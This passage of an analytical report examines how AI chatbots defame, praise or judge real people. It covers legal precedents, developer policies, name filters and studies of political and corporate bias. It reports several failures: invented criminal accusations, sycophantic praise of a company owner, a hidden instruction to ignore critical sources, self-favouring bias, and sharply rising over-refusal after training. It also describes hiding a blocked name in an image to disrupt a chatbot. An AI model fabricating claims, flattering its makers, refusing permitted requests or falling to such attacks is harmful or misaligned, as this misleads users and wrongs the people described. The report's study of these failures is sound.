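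Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to the country's copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice shared without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire.

These newer rights would not have helped Angwin, because Grammarly used neither her voice nor her face. They suit cases such as the class action against xAI over Grok's sexualised images. Americans whose names are put on text they didn't write still depend on the older state statutes.

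England has no general right of publicity, but under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person can object to being falsely presented as the author of a literary work. Alan Clark, a politician known for his diaries, relied on this rule in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had been running a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The newspaper had named the real writer in the introduction to each column, but the judge found that many readers would still be misled, and Clark won. In England, Ruth Oddie could cite this case against a company that relied on small print. She would still have to show that the company had issued the review to the public, which is doubtful if one student received it privately. A comment as short as "Sharpen the opening" also probably isn't a literary work.

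### The invented quotation

An AI system can also use one real person's name to attack another. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Oddie called a fellow novelist, Martin Pell, "a plagiarist", though she has never mentioned him. Both novelists would have a grievance, but their claims would differ.

Pell's claim is ordinary defamation. Evidence can show whether he copied other people's work, and attributing the accusation to Oddie does not excuse the company. The attribution may well make the harm worse, because readers will assume that another novelist knows what she is talking about. He has no good claim against Oddie, who published nothing, though he might threaten to sue her before learning that.

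Pell's case is weaker if the invented remark is that his novels are dull. The remark is an opinion, but the claim that Oddie made it is a false statement of fact. A court might hold that that false statement concerns only her. Pell could reply that readers care who condemned a book, and that a false report of a bad review from an eminent novelist can lose him sales just as a false report of a lawsuit can. Courts have given little guidance on this.

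Oddie can sue for defamation if the words make her look bad. The leading American case is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which a psychoanalyst said that a journalist had invented quotations of him boasting about himself. The Supreme Court explained that a made-up quotation can injure the supposed speaker by attributing a false fact to him, such as a confession to a crime, or by suggesting an unpleasant attitude that he doesn't have. Readers who believe that Oddie makes baseless accusations against rivals will think less of her. If she is a public figure, she must prove actual malice, and like Keene she would have a much stronger case if the chatbot repeated the remark after she had complained.

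The right of publicity would help her less. The chatbot used her name to report something about her, which resembles news even though it is false. New York has made an exception for extensive invention. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won under the state's privacy statute against the publisher of a children's biography full of imaginary dialogue, and the court relied on the fact that the author knew he was making it up. A fabricated interview with Oddie would be closer to that book than a single sentence would. False endorsement is relevant only if the remark promotes something, for example if an AI-written shopping guide claimed that she prefers one writing course to Pell's.

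In the European Union, both novelists could also demand correction under the GDPR. An invented quotation is easier to correct than an opinion, because the company would hold a record of words that nobody said.

The user may share the blame. The law firm Benesch asks who publishes a defamatory answer when a chatbot gives it only because of a particular prompt. If a user asks for a comic quarrel between the two novelists, nobody reading it in that conversation will take it as a report of a real quarrel. But if the user then posts Oddie's lines as a real quotation, the user has made the accusation.

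In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised on its cover the first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who had not been seen in public since his skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had generated his answers, but the magazine disclosed this only inside the issue. The publisher dismissed the editor and later paid the family €200,000, although the interview did not use his voice or insult anyone.

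## The rules developers set for talk about named people

*Die Aktuelle* could print its Schumacher interview only because a chatbot had generated answers in his name. Courts deal with such cases after they happen, but the company that builds the model can try to prevent them. Most large developers now publish rules that affect what their systems write about real people.

Developers set two kinds of rules. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the product, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to match it. A usage policy that bans using a chatbot to defame people covers a user who asks for a smear, but not one who asks an innocent question and gets a false answer. Whoever searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth", for example, broke no usage policy.

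### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the *Model Spec* (2025), which it revises from time to time. The October 2025 version gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. Users can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else, and hints in the context are enough to override a guideline. How strongly a rule protects someone therefore depends on its level as well as its wording.

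OpenAI treats privacy as a root rule. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, a user in Toronto can have the mayor's office telephone number but not her personal one. OpenAI also counts withholding the office number on privacy grounds as a violation.

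Under OpenAI's user-level default on insults, the model should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless the user explicitly asks for it. In OpenAI's examples, the model should sympathise with a user who complains that a coworker types slowly, without mocking the coworker, and should write jokes about a balding professor when he asks for them himself. OpenAI gives no example of the harder case, in which a user asks for jokes about a named coworker to post in the office chat. As worded, the rule would probably allow these jokes if the user explicitly asked for them, as long as they avoided characteristics such as religion or disability.

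In its discussion of risk, OpenAI lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an execution error, alongside giving the wrong dose of a medicine. It suggests avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and helping users to decide for themselves. The classification is sensible, because ChatGPT invented an embezzlement charge against Mark Walters without being asked to. But OpenAI treats such an accusation as a mistake to make less often, whereas it forbids the model from ever disclosing a private telephone number.

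OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values around which the company reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, including minimising harm and being honest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, but noted that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on root rules as a way to stop models exposing private information or breaking applicable laws. He thinks this change is a mistake. Defamation law is presumably one of the applicable laws, but it would be hard for a model to apply, since a sentence such as "she is careless" may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

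Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The example of the mayor's telephone number has the same problem. A harder example would be a tenant asking whether a landlord with two angry reviews is dishonest.

OpenAI does not promise that its models follow its Model Spec. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

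### Five companies compared

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of all political views. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive issues and may decline to give them when asked. It should still state plainly what the evidence shows. Claude could therefore report a senator's conviction but would not ordinarily add that she is a bad senator.

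The table also draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 usage policies, Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and its guidelines for the Gemini app, Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models, and xAI's 2025 policy and published instructions for Grok. Companies often revise such pages, so some entries may go out of date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
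| Defamation | Users may not defame people. The 2025 Model Spec treats damaging falsehoods as errors to reduce. | Users may not spread deceptive information about a person. | Users may not defame people, under Google's general terms. | Users may not create defamatory statements. | Users must obey the law. |
| Private individuals | No private or sensitive information, even if it is online. | Users may not violate privacy. Claude should weigh it against other values. | No use of personal data without legally required consent. | No private or sensitive information without the right to use it. | Users may not violate a person's privacy. |
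| Public figures | Generally public information is allowed if disclosure is unlikely to cause harm. | Instructions published in 2025 tell Claude to avoid fiction about real public figures. | No deceptive impersonation. | No impersonation without consent or legal right. | Users may not violate the right of publicity. |
| Satire | No rule found on satire as such. Insults are allowed on explicit request. | Honesty rules cover sincere statements, not role-play. | Exceptions are possible for artistic purposes. | No rule found. | No rule found. |
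| Opinions of politicians | Neutral by default. Speeches for a candidate are allowed, but persuasion aimed at particular people or groups is not. | No volunteered opinions on divisive issues. | A range of views on contested subjects. | Llama should be able to explain both sides. | Instructions published in 2025 tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. |

Most entries in the first row restrict users. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app come closer to a rule for the model, because they direct it to avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm somebody's health, safety or finances. They do not list reputation. A false claim about a lawsuit might count as financial harm if it drives away a solar contractor's customers, but a false claim about a murder conviction would be harder to fit into these categories.

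The companies are also more careful about judging politicians than about judging anyone else. A user who asks whether a senator is honest should get several views from most of these systems. None of the rules in the table clearly require the same restraint about Dr Marrable, the imaginary surgeon. This reverses the priorities of American defamation law, which gives private people more protection than public figures. The likely reason is that companies fear accusations of political bias, and politicians can hold hearings about it. Nobody is watching for patterns in what chatbots tell people about surgeons and landlords.

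OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from using its services to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through social scoring. Its terms also forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. But people who ask a chatbot about an applicant usually want help with that decision, and the chatbot may answer anyway.

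The public documents may also differ from the instructions a company gives its own staff. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set standards for the company's chatbots. It allowed Meta's AI to write an article falsely claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, if the article stated that the claim was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The rule relied on the disclaimer, which anyone copying the article could leave out.

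### Training, instructions and refusals

Developers apply their rules mostly through training. People or other models compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Few companies publish the details, but a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL publishes them for its Apertus models. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured how the models changed at each stage.

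The training that brought the models closer to the project's published charter also made them refuse difficult borderline prompts far more often. The smaller model's score on a test of alignment with the charter rose from 33.4 after the first stage of this training to 66.7 in the released version, while its refusal rate on the borderline prompts rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those prompts should be refused, so the trend matters more than the exact figures, and the prompts were not chosen to test talk about named people.

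Training cannot supply facts about an obscure person that the model has never seen, so at best it can teach the model to reply that it has no information. The project removes personal information from its training data, so a model has fewer real secrets to reveal, but it can still falsely accuse someone of a crime.

A company can change a chatbot's written instructions, the hidden text that precedes every conversation, in minutes and without retraining the model. A single sentence there can affect millions of answers. In July 2025 xAI accidentally reactivated old instructions that encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people. For about sixteen hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks and abuse on X, some of it about named users. xAI apologised and removed the code.

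The simplest rule is to refuse to answer. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections and political figures during the 2024 elections and kept the restrictions into 2025. When TechCrunch tested Gemini in March 2025, the chatbot wrongly called Donald Trump the "former president" and then declined to answer a follow-up question, so the restrictions did not prevent the error and kept Gemini from correcting it.

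A refusal can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If a chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the allegations against a teacher, the user will probably conclude that there are some. "I found no reliable information about this person" is safer, if true, because it gives no such hint. A blanket refusal would also hide real convictions, which someone choosing a babysitter has good reason to ask about. OpenAI has moved away from broad refusals, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* embraces "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

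### Searching, and the professor's own article

Searching the web before answering gives a model something better than guesswork to rely on. An early failure shows why guesswork is still a problem. In 2023 Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, with quotations from newspapers. One answer named Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University, and described a former student's complaint about a class trip to Alaska, citing a *Washington Post* article from March 2018. The article, trip and complaint did not exist, and ChatGPT also placed Turley at the wrong university.

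Turley wrote about the experience in *USA Today*. When *Washington Post* reporters then asked Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, it repeated the accusation without his denial and cited his article as a source. Anyone who publicly denies a false claim runs the same risk, because the denial may be the only page on the web that contains the claim.

Newer models read sources much better than the 2023 version of Bing did. But the summaries of Keene's story show that a correct page in the search results does not guarantee a correct answer.

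### The names ChatGPT could not write

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that did the same, including Jonathan Turley, Brian Hood, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the television journalist David Faber and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data-protection authority.

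Hood was an obvious person to include on such a list because ChatGPT had made false claims about him. In the early 2000s he worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank that printed banknotes, and he told the authorities that people there were bribing foreign officials to win contracts. By 2023 he was the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Members of the public told him that ChatGPT had described him as one of the guilty parties and claimed that he had gone to prison. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI that March and gave it 28 days to fix the error. A lawsuit might have been the world's first defamation case over a chatbot's output, but he never sued.

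The model had reversed Hood's role. Reports of the scandal would have named him near words such as "bribery" and "prison", much as accounts of Keene's life mention a serial killer. Whistleblowers, witnesses and victims are all exposed to this kind of error because articles name them alongside the offenders.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon removed the block. It did not explain why it had blocked each of the other names. The filter stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but also from describing him as a whistleblower. Turley, who had wanted the company to stop spreading a falsehood, complained that it had in effect erased him.

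The filter matched only the name, so it also affected everyone else who had it. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list with that name on it. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for finding weaknesses in language models, showed that somebody could end another user's session by hiding a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image. The owner of a web page could also have put a blocked name on it to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

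A more precise filter would use a second model to check whether a sentence makes a damaging, unsupported claim about a person. It could allow "Hood exposed the bribery" and block "Hood went to prison for bribery", but only if it had accurate information about what Hood did.

### Requests and withdrawals

Developers also let people report false answers. European law gives people a right to have errors about them corrected, but elsewhere the decision is largely up to the company. Keene's experience suggests that companies find it hard to fix a reported error for every phrasing of the question.

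Requests are harder still to honour when anybody can download the model, because the developer cannot change copies that other people run. The Apertus project tried to solve this in 2025 by offering a file that reflects the deletion requests it has received. Businesses that use the model can apply the file as an output filter, and the project advises them to download a new one every six months. A business that ignores this advice will go on running the model without the deletions, and the person who asked for them may not know which business it is.

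A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. On October 30, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of small models that people can download. Somebody had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had been accused of rape. It answered that during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Its links led to error pages or unrelated articles. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation or trooper existed, and that she had first run for the state senate in 1998.

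She rejected the word "hallucination" and called the answer defamation by a Google-owned model. She also linked the answer to the false claims about Robby Starbuck, many of which came from Gemma, and accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives. One false answer cannot establish a pattern, and nobody appears to have published a comparison large enough to test for one.

Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which it had never intended. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and copies already downloaded still worked. Google has continued the series, and Xu and colleagues cite a Gemma 4 model from 2026. The withdrawal therefore left the model itself largely unaffected, but it removed an easy way for the public to mistake Gemma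 for a reference work.

Keene's repeated complaints suggest that few people could get a result as quickly as a senator did. Removing a small model from one website also costs much less than removing AI Overviews from Google's search engine.

### What the compliance tests found

The Apertus team tested for defamation before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026. Xu and colleagues imagined an ordinary user who looks up a real private person and gets damaging information that is partly wrong. They ran two kinds of test by hand. One used a two-stage prompt that assumed the person had been involved in a nonexistent lawsuit, to see whether the model would accept the false premise. The other checked whether the model would write a biography accurate enough to identify the person but wrong about their life.

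The tests covered English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Serbian was included because it has relatively little training text but many speakers in Switzerland. Results varied a lot by language and by name. In the vast majority of cases the models declined to write a biography. Otherwise they added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. The models rejected the false lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

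The team decided not to delay the release over this, since it judged the models better than other widely used open ones. The Serbian result is still worrying because it suggests that people whose names come up mostly in smaller languages get less protection. Less is also likely to be written about them online, which leaves the model with less information to contradict the accusation. The same weakness appeared in the tests on dangerous health advice, so it probably is not specific to defamation.

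Xu and colleagues describe these results without giving the number of prompts or the failure rates, so nobody can compare them with another company's. The high refusal rates on borderline prompts also make the results harder to interpret. A model that refuses most questions about private people will rarely defame them, but it may also refuse to mention a contractor's real fraud conviction. Anyone can remove a downloadable model's tendency to refuse, so the team also tested versions with it removed for dangers such as weapons. It did not list defamation among the risks it tested that way.

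In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can apply a written policy to somebody else's conversation, which is the job of the more precise filter described above. They built 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas of risk and wrote three policies for each one, with about twenty rules per policy on average. Fifteen systems had to name exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken.

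In one example, a user who is collecting a named person's public social media posts asks for advice. At the simplest level, each rule stands alone, such as one requiring the chatbot to make clear that it is not giving legal advice. The second level adds exceptions and conditions. Because the user mentions an editor's deadline, a stricter rule replaces the first and requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting until a lawyer has approved it. A question about location data adds a requirement to get written consent. At the third level, the policy uses invented concepts, so the system cannot rely on what it learned in training.

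The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. A system that finds four broken rules out of five gets no credit for that conversation. The figures cover all ten areas together, so they do not measure how well GPT-5.5 detects defamation. A policy on talk about real people would look most like the second level, where rules begin to interact. For example, "Do not accuse anyone of a crime" needs an exception for convictions, another for obvious satire, and a stricter standard for private people. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by about a third between the first level and the second.

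Neither project measured what happens in ordinary use. The Apertus prompts supplied the accusation, whereas the person who asked about Keene's net worth had mentioned no crime. The Apertus tests also dealt with invented facts, so they do not show whether a model would call a surgeon careless or brilliant without a reason. Testers who ask each question only once will miss many occasional errors, and a model tested alone may behave differently once a company connects it to a search engine.

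Testing whether a model confuses one person with another would require pairs of real people with similar names, such as the two Battles, and someone would have to check every answer against the facts about both people. Companies could more easily measure the effect of complaints by repeating the original question every month after a fix. None of the five companies in the table appears to publish how often a false claim about a person comes back.

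## Praise, favouritism and whether a model should judge people at all

Developers who test how their models describe real people look for false accusations, but false praise can do harm too. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that Dr Marrable, the imaginary surgeon, has performed 2,000 operations without a death, when she has performed 300 and lost several patients. The patient chooses her, a better surgeon loses the work, and Dr Marrable may never hear about the false claim.

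### Who could sue over false praise

Dr Marrable has no defamation claim, because praise is defamatory only if it implies something discreditable. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), a chocolate company used a flattering caricature of the amateur golfer Cyril Tolley in an advertisement without asking him. The House of Lords accepted that this could be defamatory, because readers might think he had taken money and so betrayed his amateur status. A chatbot's praise of a judge for never letting her party down could be defamatory in the same way, because it implies that she is biased.

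The person praised can suffer in other ways. If a chatbot credits a job applicant with a prize she never won, an interviewer who checks may conclude that she made it up. Many American states let people sue over publicity that puts them in a "false light", even if it does not damage their reputation. But the portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and an answer to one user would probably not count as publicity.

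The other surgeon has lost income, but he cannot sue for defamation either, because the chatbot wrote nothing about him. The Lanham Act lets American businesses sue competitors over false advertising, but an AI company with no stake in Dr Marrable's practice is not advertising it. Her clinic would be advertising if it copied the sentence onto its website. An AI company might also be advertising if its chatbot falsely praised the company's own products over a rival's, though courts do not appear to have considered this.

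The patient's best precedent is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank about a client, was told that the client was good for its ordinary business, and lost more than £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that somebody who gives a careless reference can be liable to the person who relies on it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A warning that AI answers may contain mistakes could have the same effect, because the patient, unlike somebody falsely accused, has probably seen it. But English law now stops businesses from excluding liability for negligently causing death or injury, so the patient might do better than the agency.

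American courts have also held that people can be liable for dangerous praise. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials in California warmly recommended a former colleague, allegedly knowing of complaints that he had behaved sexually towards pupils. A girl at his next school said he molested her, and the state's supreme court let her sue the officials. An AI company whose chatbot recommended a babysitter would be in a much stronger position than those officials if it knew nothing about her, but not if it had been warned about her and let the chatbot go on recommending her.

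Voters who choose a candidate because of an invented achievement have no legal claim, and American legislators would struggle to give them one. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had lied about holding the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made this a crime, because a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely by being false.

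The law gives developers a reason to prefer flattering errors to damaging ones. Robby Starbuck complained that Meta's AI had made false accusations about him, and he received a settlement and a role advising the company on AI. Someone who complained that a chatbot was too kind to a rival would have little legal leverage.

### Favouritism in descriptions of politicians

Favouritism doesn't require false statements. Labandibar (2026), in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, describes asking ChatGPT about the election in Ohio's 7th congressional district and accepting its offer of a "neutral side-by-side comparison". ChatGPT listed the incumbent's committee posts and achievements, then stated that the challenger had no record in Congress. Labandibar volunteers to make candidates more visible to chatbots, so she is not a neutral observer, and one district is weak evidence.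 But this kind of bias is plausible, because officeholders generate far more text than their challengers.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, living and dead, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They tested each model in up to six languages. The first request didn't ask for an opinion, so the scores reflect judgements the models included in ordinary descriptions.

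American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of these differences may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions.

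These differences do not show which model is unfair, since some politicians deserve worse ratings than others. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (*Democratic or Authoritarian?*, 2025) partly avoid this problem by asking about the same leaders in two languages. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether a leader "can get things done", and asked eight models to answer them about the leaders of 197 states. The average answers run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

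In English, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.12 for leaders of democracies and −0.03 for authoritarian leaders. All eight models rated the democratic leaders higher in both English and Mandarin, which many people would call good judgement. But all eight rated the authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average for them rose from −0.09 to 0.09, and the average from Ministral-8B, a small French model, rose from −0.21 to 0.28. A leader's record is the same in both languages, so at least one of the ratings must be wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each question only once per leader and language, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any one leader.

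*AuAu* (2026), which proposes a different test for authoritarian tendencies, objects that ratings of leaders measure a model's associations with political figures, not whether its output is authoritarian. That is a good objection to using the ratings as evidence of a model's politics, but it matters less when the question is how models judge people. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, warns against guessing a model's preferences from the country it comes from. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

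Newer chatbots rarely state a political preference outright. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 ChatGPT users in five American states who asked about the midterm elections from their own accounts in the last days of the campaign. Each participant asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without knowing whether memory had been on.

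Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation. But with memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. The effect is too small for a user to notice. The figures are preliminary, but if they hold up, a senator's supporters will read a slightly kinder account of her than her opponents do.

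The evidence on less famous people is thinner and more worrying. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model had little specific information about a politician, it seemed to rely on the name. Politicians with the same first name appeared more alike than members of the same party. An earlier study it cites found that models rated Russian and Hungarian names lower than Western ones, and women's names higher than men's, even after allowing for politics. Most people a chatbot might judge are much more obscure than these politicians.

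### Judging the company's own people

Models also tend to favour the companies that built them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names beside each word. They also varied the line in the hidden instructions that told each model its identity. When that line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 38% of its answers favoured OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over Google's Sundar Pichai. When it named a competitor, 9% did. GPT-4o preferred Pichai in both cases, probably because his press coverage is more favourable, but by a smaller margin when it was identified as ChatGPT.

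The same thing happened when Lehr and colleagues posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave an average of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. It favoured the candidate who praised Gemini when told that it was Gemini. Instructing the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias in tests of this kind. The differences are small, but they could decide which of two similar candidates gets a job.

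Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much each company's models favoured their own company, adjusting for how bad each story was and how positive each model was in general. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

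The results don't show whether the companies intended this partiality. A company might train its models to protect it deliberately, or accidentally, for example by training them on its employees' writing. For all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model tested was the least partial. That may be progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test.

### Grok and Elon Musk

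Grok's answers about Elon Musk, who runs xAI, show how quickly a model's verdict on one person can change. In January 2025 users asked the chatbot whether Musk was a good person. It answered no and gave reasons that included spreading misinformation and labour practices at his companies, as reported by Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*

The next month, a data scientist's post about Grok went viral. According to Deccan Herald (2025), the chatbot had named Donald Trump as someone who deserved the death penalty, citing his attempts to overturn the 2020 election and allegations of fraud and sexual misconduct. When The Verge asked who deserved it purely for their influence on public debate and technology, Grok named Musk. Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, called the answers "really terrible and a bad failure from Grok". The company changed the system so that it replied,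 "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice."

Around the same time, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets the public read, instructing it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Babuschkin said that the line was added without permission by an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" (Fortune, 2025). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025), and xAI reversed it after users complained.

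If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told millions of people about its owner and the president without anybody checking. The line only excluded critical evidence and did not tell Grok to praise either man, so Grok could have given a polite, sourced answer that was still badly one-sided. Outsiders caught it because xAI publishes Grok's instructions, which many companies do not do for their own models.

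Grok went to the other extreme in November 2025, when the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked it to identify "the single greatest person in history" and it chose Musk, praising his rockets, electric cars and work on AI safety. According to MobileSyrup (2025), it also called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, a better fighter than Mike Tyson and a better film star than Tom Cruise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the posts then disappeared from X.

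Musk said users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", meaning prompts designed to make a model misbehave. The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended. Suzdaltsev's question, for example, let Grok pick anybody who has ever lived. Some users were surely trying to get absurd answers, and people share the funniest ones, so the screenshots don't show how often Grok gave them. But manipulation could have produced absurd answers about anyone, and Musk did not explain why Grok's were about him.

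Nobody outside xAI knows why Grok praised Musk so extravagantly, and the praise mostly embarrassed him. None of the people Grok ranked below him could have sued, since no reader would take the comparisons literally. If Grok had been only 15% kinder about Musk, the bias would have been much harder to notice, and Finke and Casper's results for later versions suggest a subtler bias of this kind. They showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about how Grok had looked up Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and asked how they should change their dealings with xAI. The response was "No changes needed", with praise for the company's transparency.

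### The arguments about judging

Some people think that models should judge public figures because powerful people need critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) makes this argument from international human rights law, which gives political criticism especially strong protection. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, treats a model as one of the tools people use to speak. If a model will not help people criticise a ruler, the many products that other companies build on it will not either.

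Judgements about people are also useful. Someone who asks about a builder wants to know whether to hire him, and a list of facts leaves them with the hard part, which is weighing those facts. *Polistemics* (2026) cites estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters used chatbots during the 2024 British election campaign, and that 24% of people now use generative AI every week to find information.

Honesty is also an argument for letting models judge people. Under Anthropic's constitution, its models should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". If a court has convicted a fund manager of stealing from his clients, telling an investor that opinions of him differ would be more misleading than giving a blunt answer.

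The objection from scale is that one system repeats its judgement to everybody who asks. Finke and Casper contrast humans' varied biases with those of AI systems, which are "copied across hundreds of millions of instances identically". A restaurant can survive one unfair critic because there are other critics. Buyl and colleagues accept that the choice of model is not neutral, but they don't want regulators to impose neutrality, because they think what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology. They prefer having many models with different outlooks, an idea they take from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, and preventing a few companies from dominating. This would help someone who consults several models, but most people probably use one.

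OpenAI's objection concerns the user. Its Model Spec describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy", so OpenAI wants models to support people's thinking without steering it. Stephanie Brandl, a researcher who tested chatbots' political advice, argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that it is nearly impossible for users to critically assess the information they receive.

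People whom a model judges also get no chance to answer. Journalists normally ask for comment before they publish an accusation, and English courts have penalised those who leave out the other side. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), the *Sunday Times* lost its defence to a libel claim by a former Irish prime minister partly because it had omitted his explanation. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that forced newspapers to print replies, but the person attacked can at least read the article and write to a rival paper. Someone whom a chatbot calls dishonest in a private conversation does not know about the accusation and so cannot reply.

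Philosophers who write about blame add an objection about *standing*, the idea that a true criticism can be out of place because of who makes it. G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that critics can lose the right to condemn an act if they have done something similar or had a part in it. A chatbot that invents facts is poorly placed to call a journalist careless. T. M. Scanlon's account of blame raises a deeper difficulty. He holds that blaming people means changing one's relationship with them because of what they have done, for example by withdrawing trust or friendship. A model has no such relationship with the surgeon it calls careless, so on this view it can describe her as blameworthy but cannot blame her.

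The argument that models lack the moral standing to judge people is stronger against condemnation than against advice. Someone who asks whether a builder is reliable wants a prediction about his work, and a prediction can be accurate whether or not its source has moral standing. The objection that models know too little about private people is harder to answer. If a model has no real information about the builder and guesses from his first name, its verdict is worthless to the user and unfair to the builder.

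### What a refusal costs

A model that declined to judge anyone would avoid these problems, but refusals have drawbacks too, and models do not refuse evenly. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models with requests about governments and leaders in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey were the five that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests for critical protest flyers or satirical limericks about those five, and 14% of such requests about the others.

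The table shows how many protest flyers three of the models wrote about named leaders, out of five requests for each.

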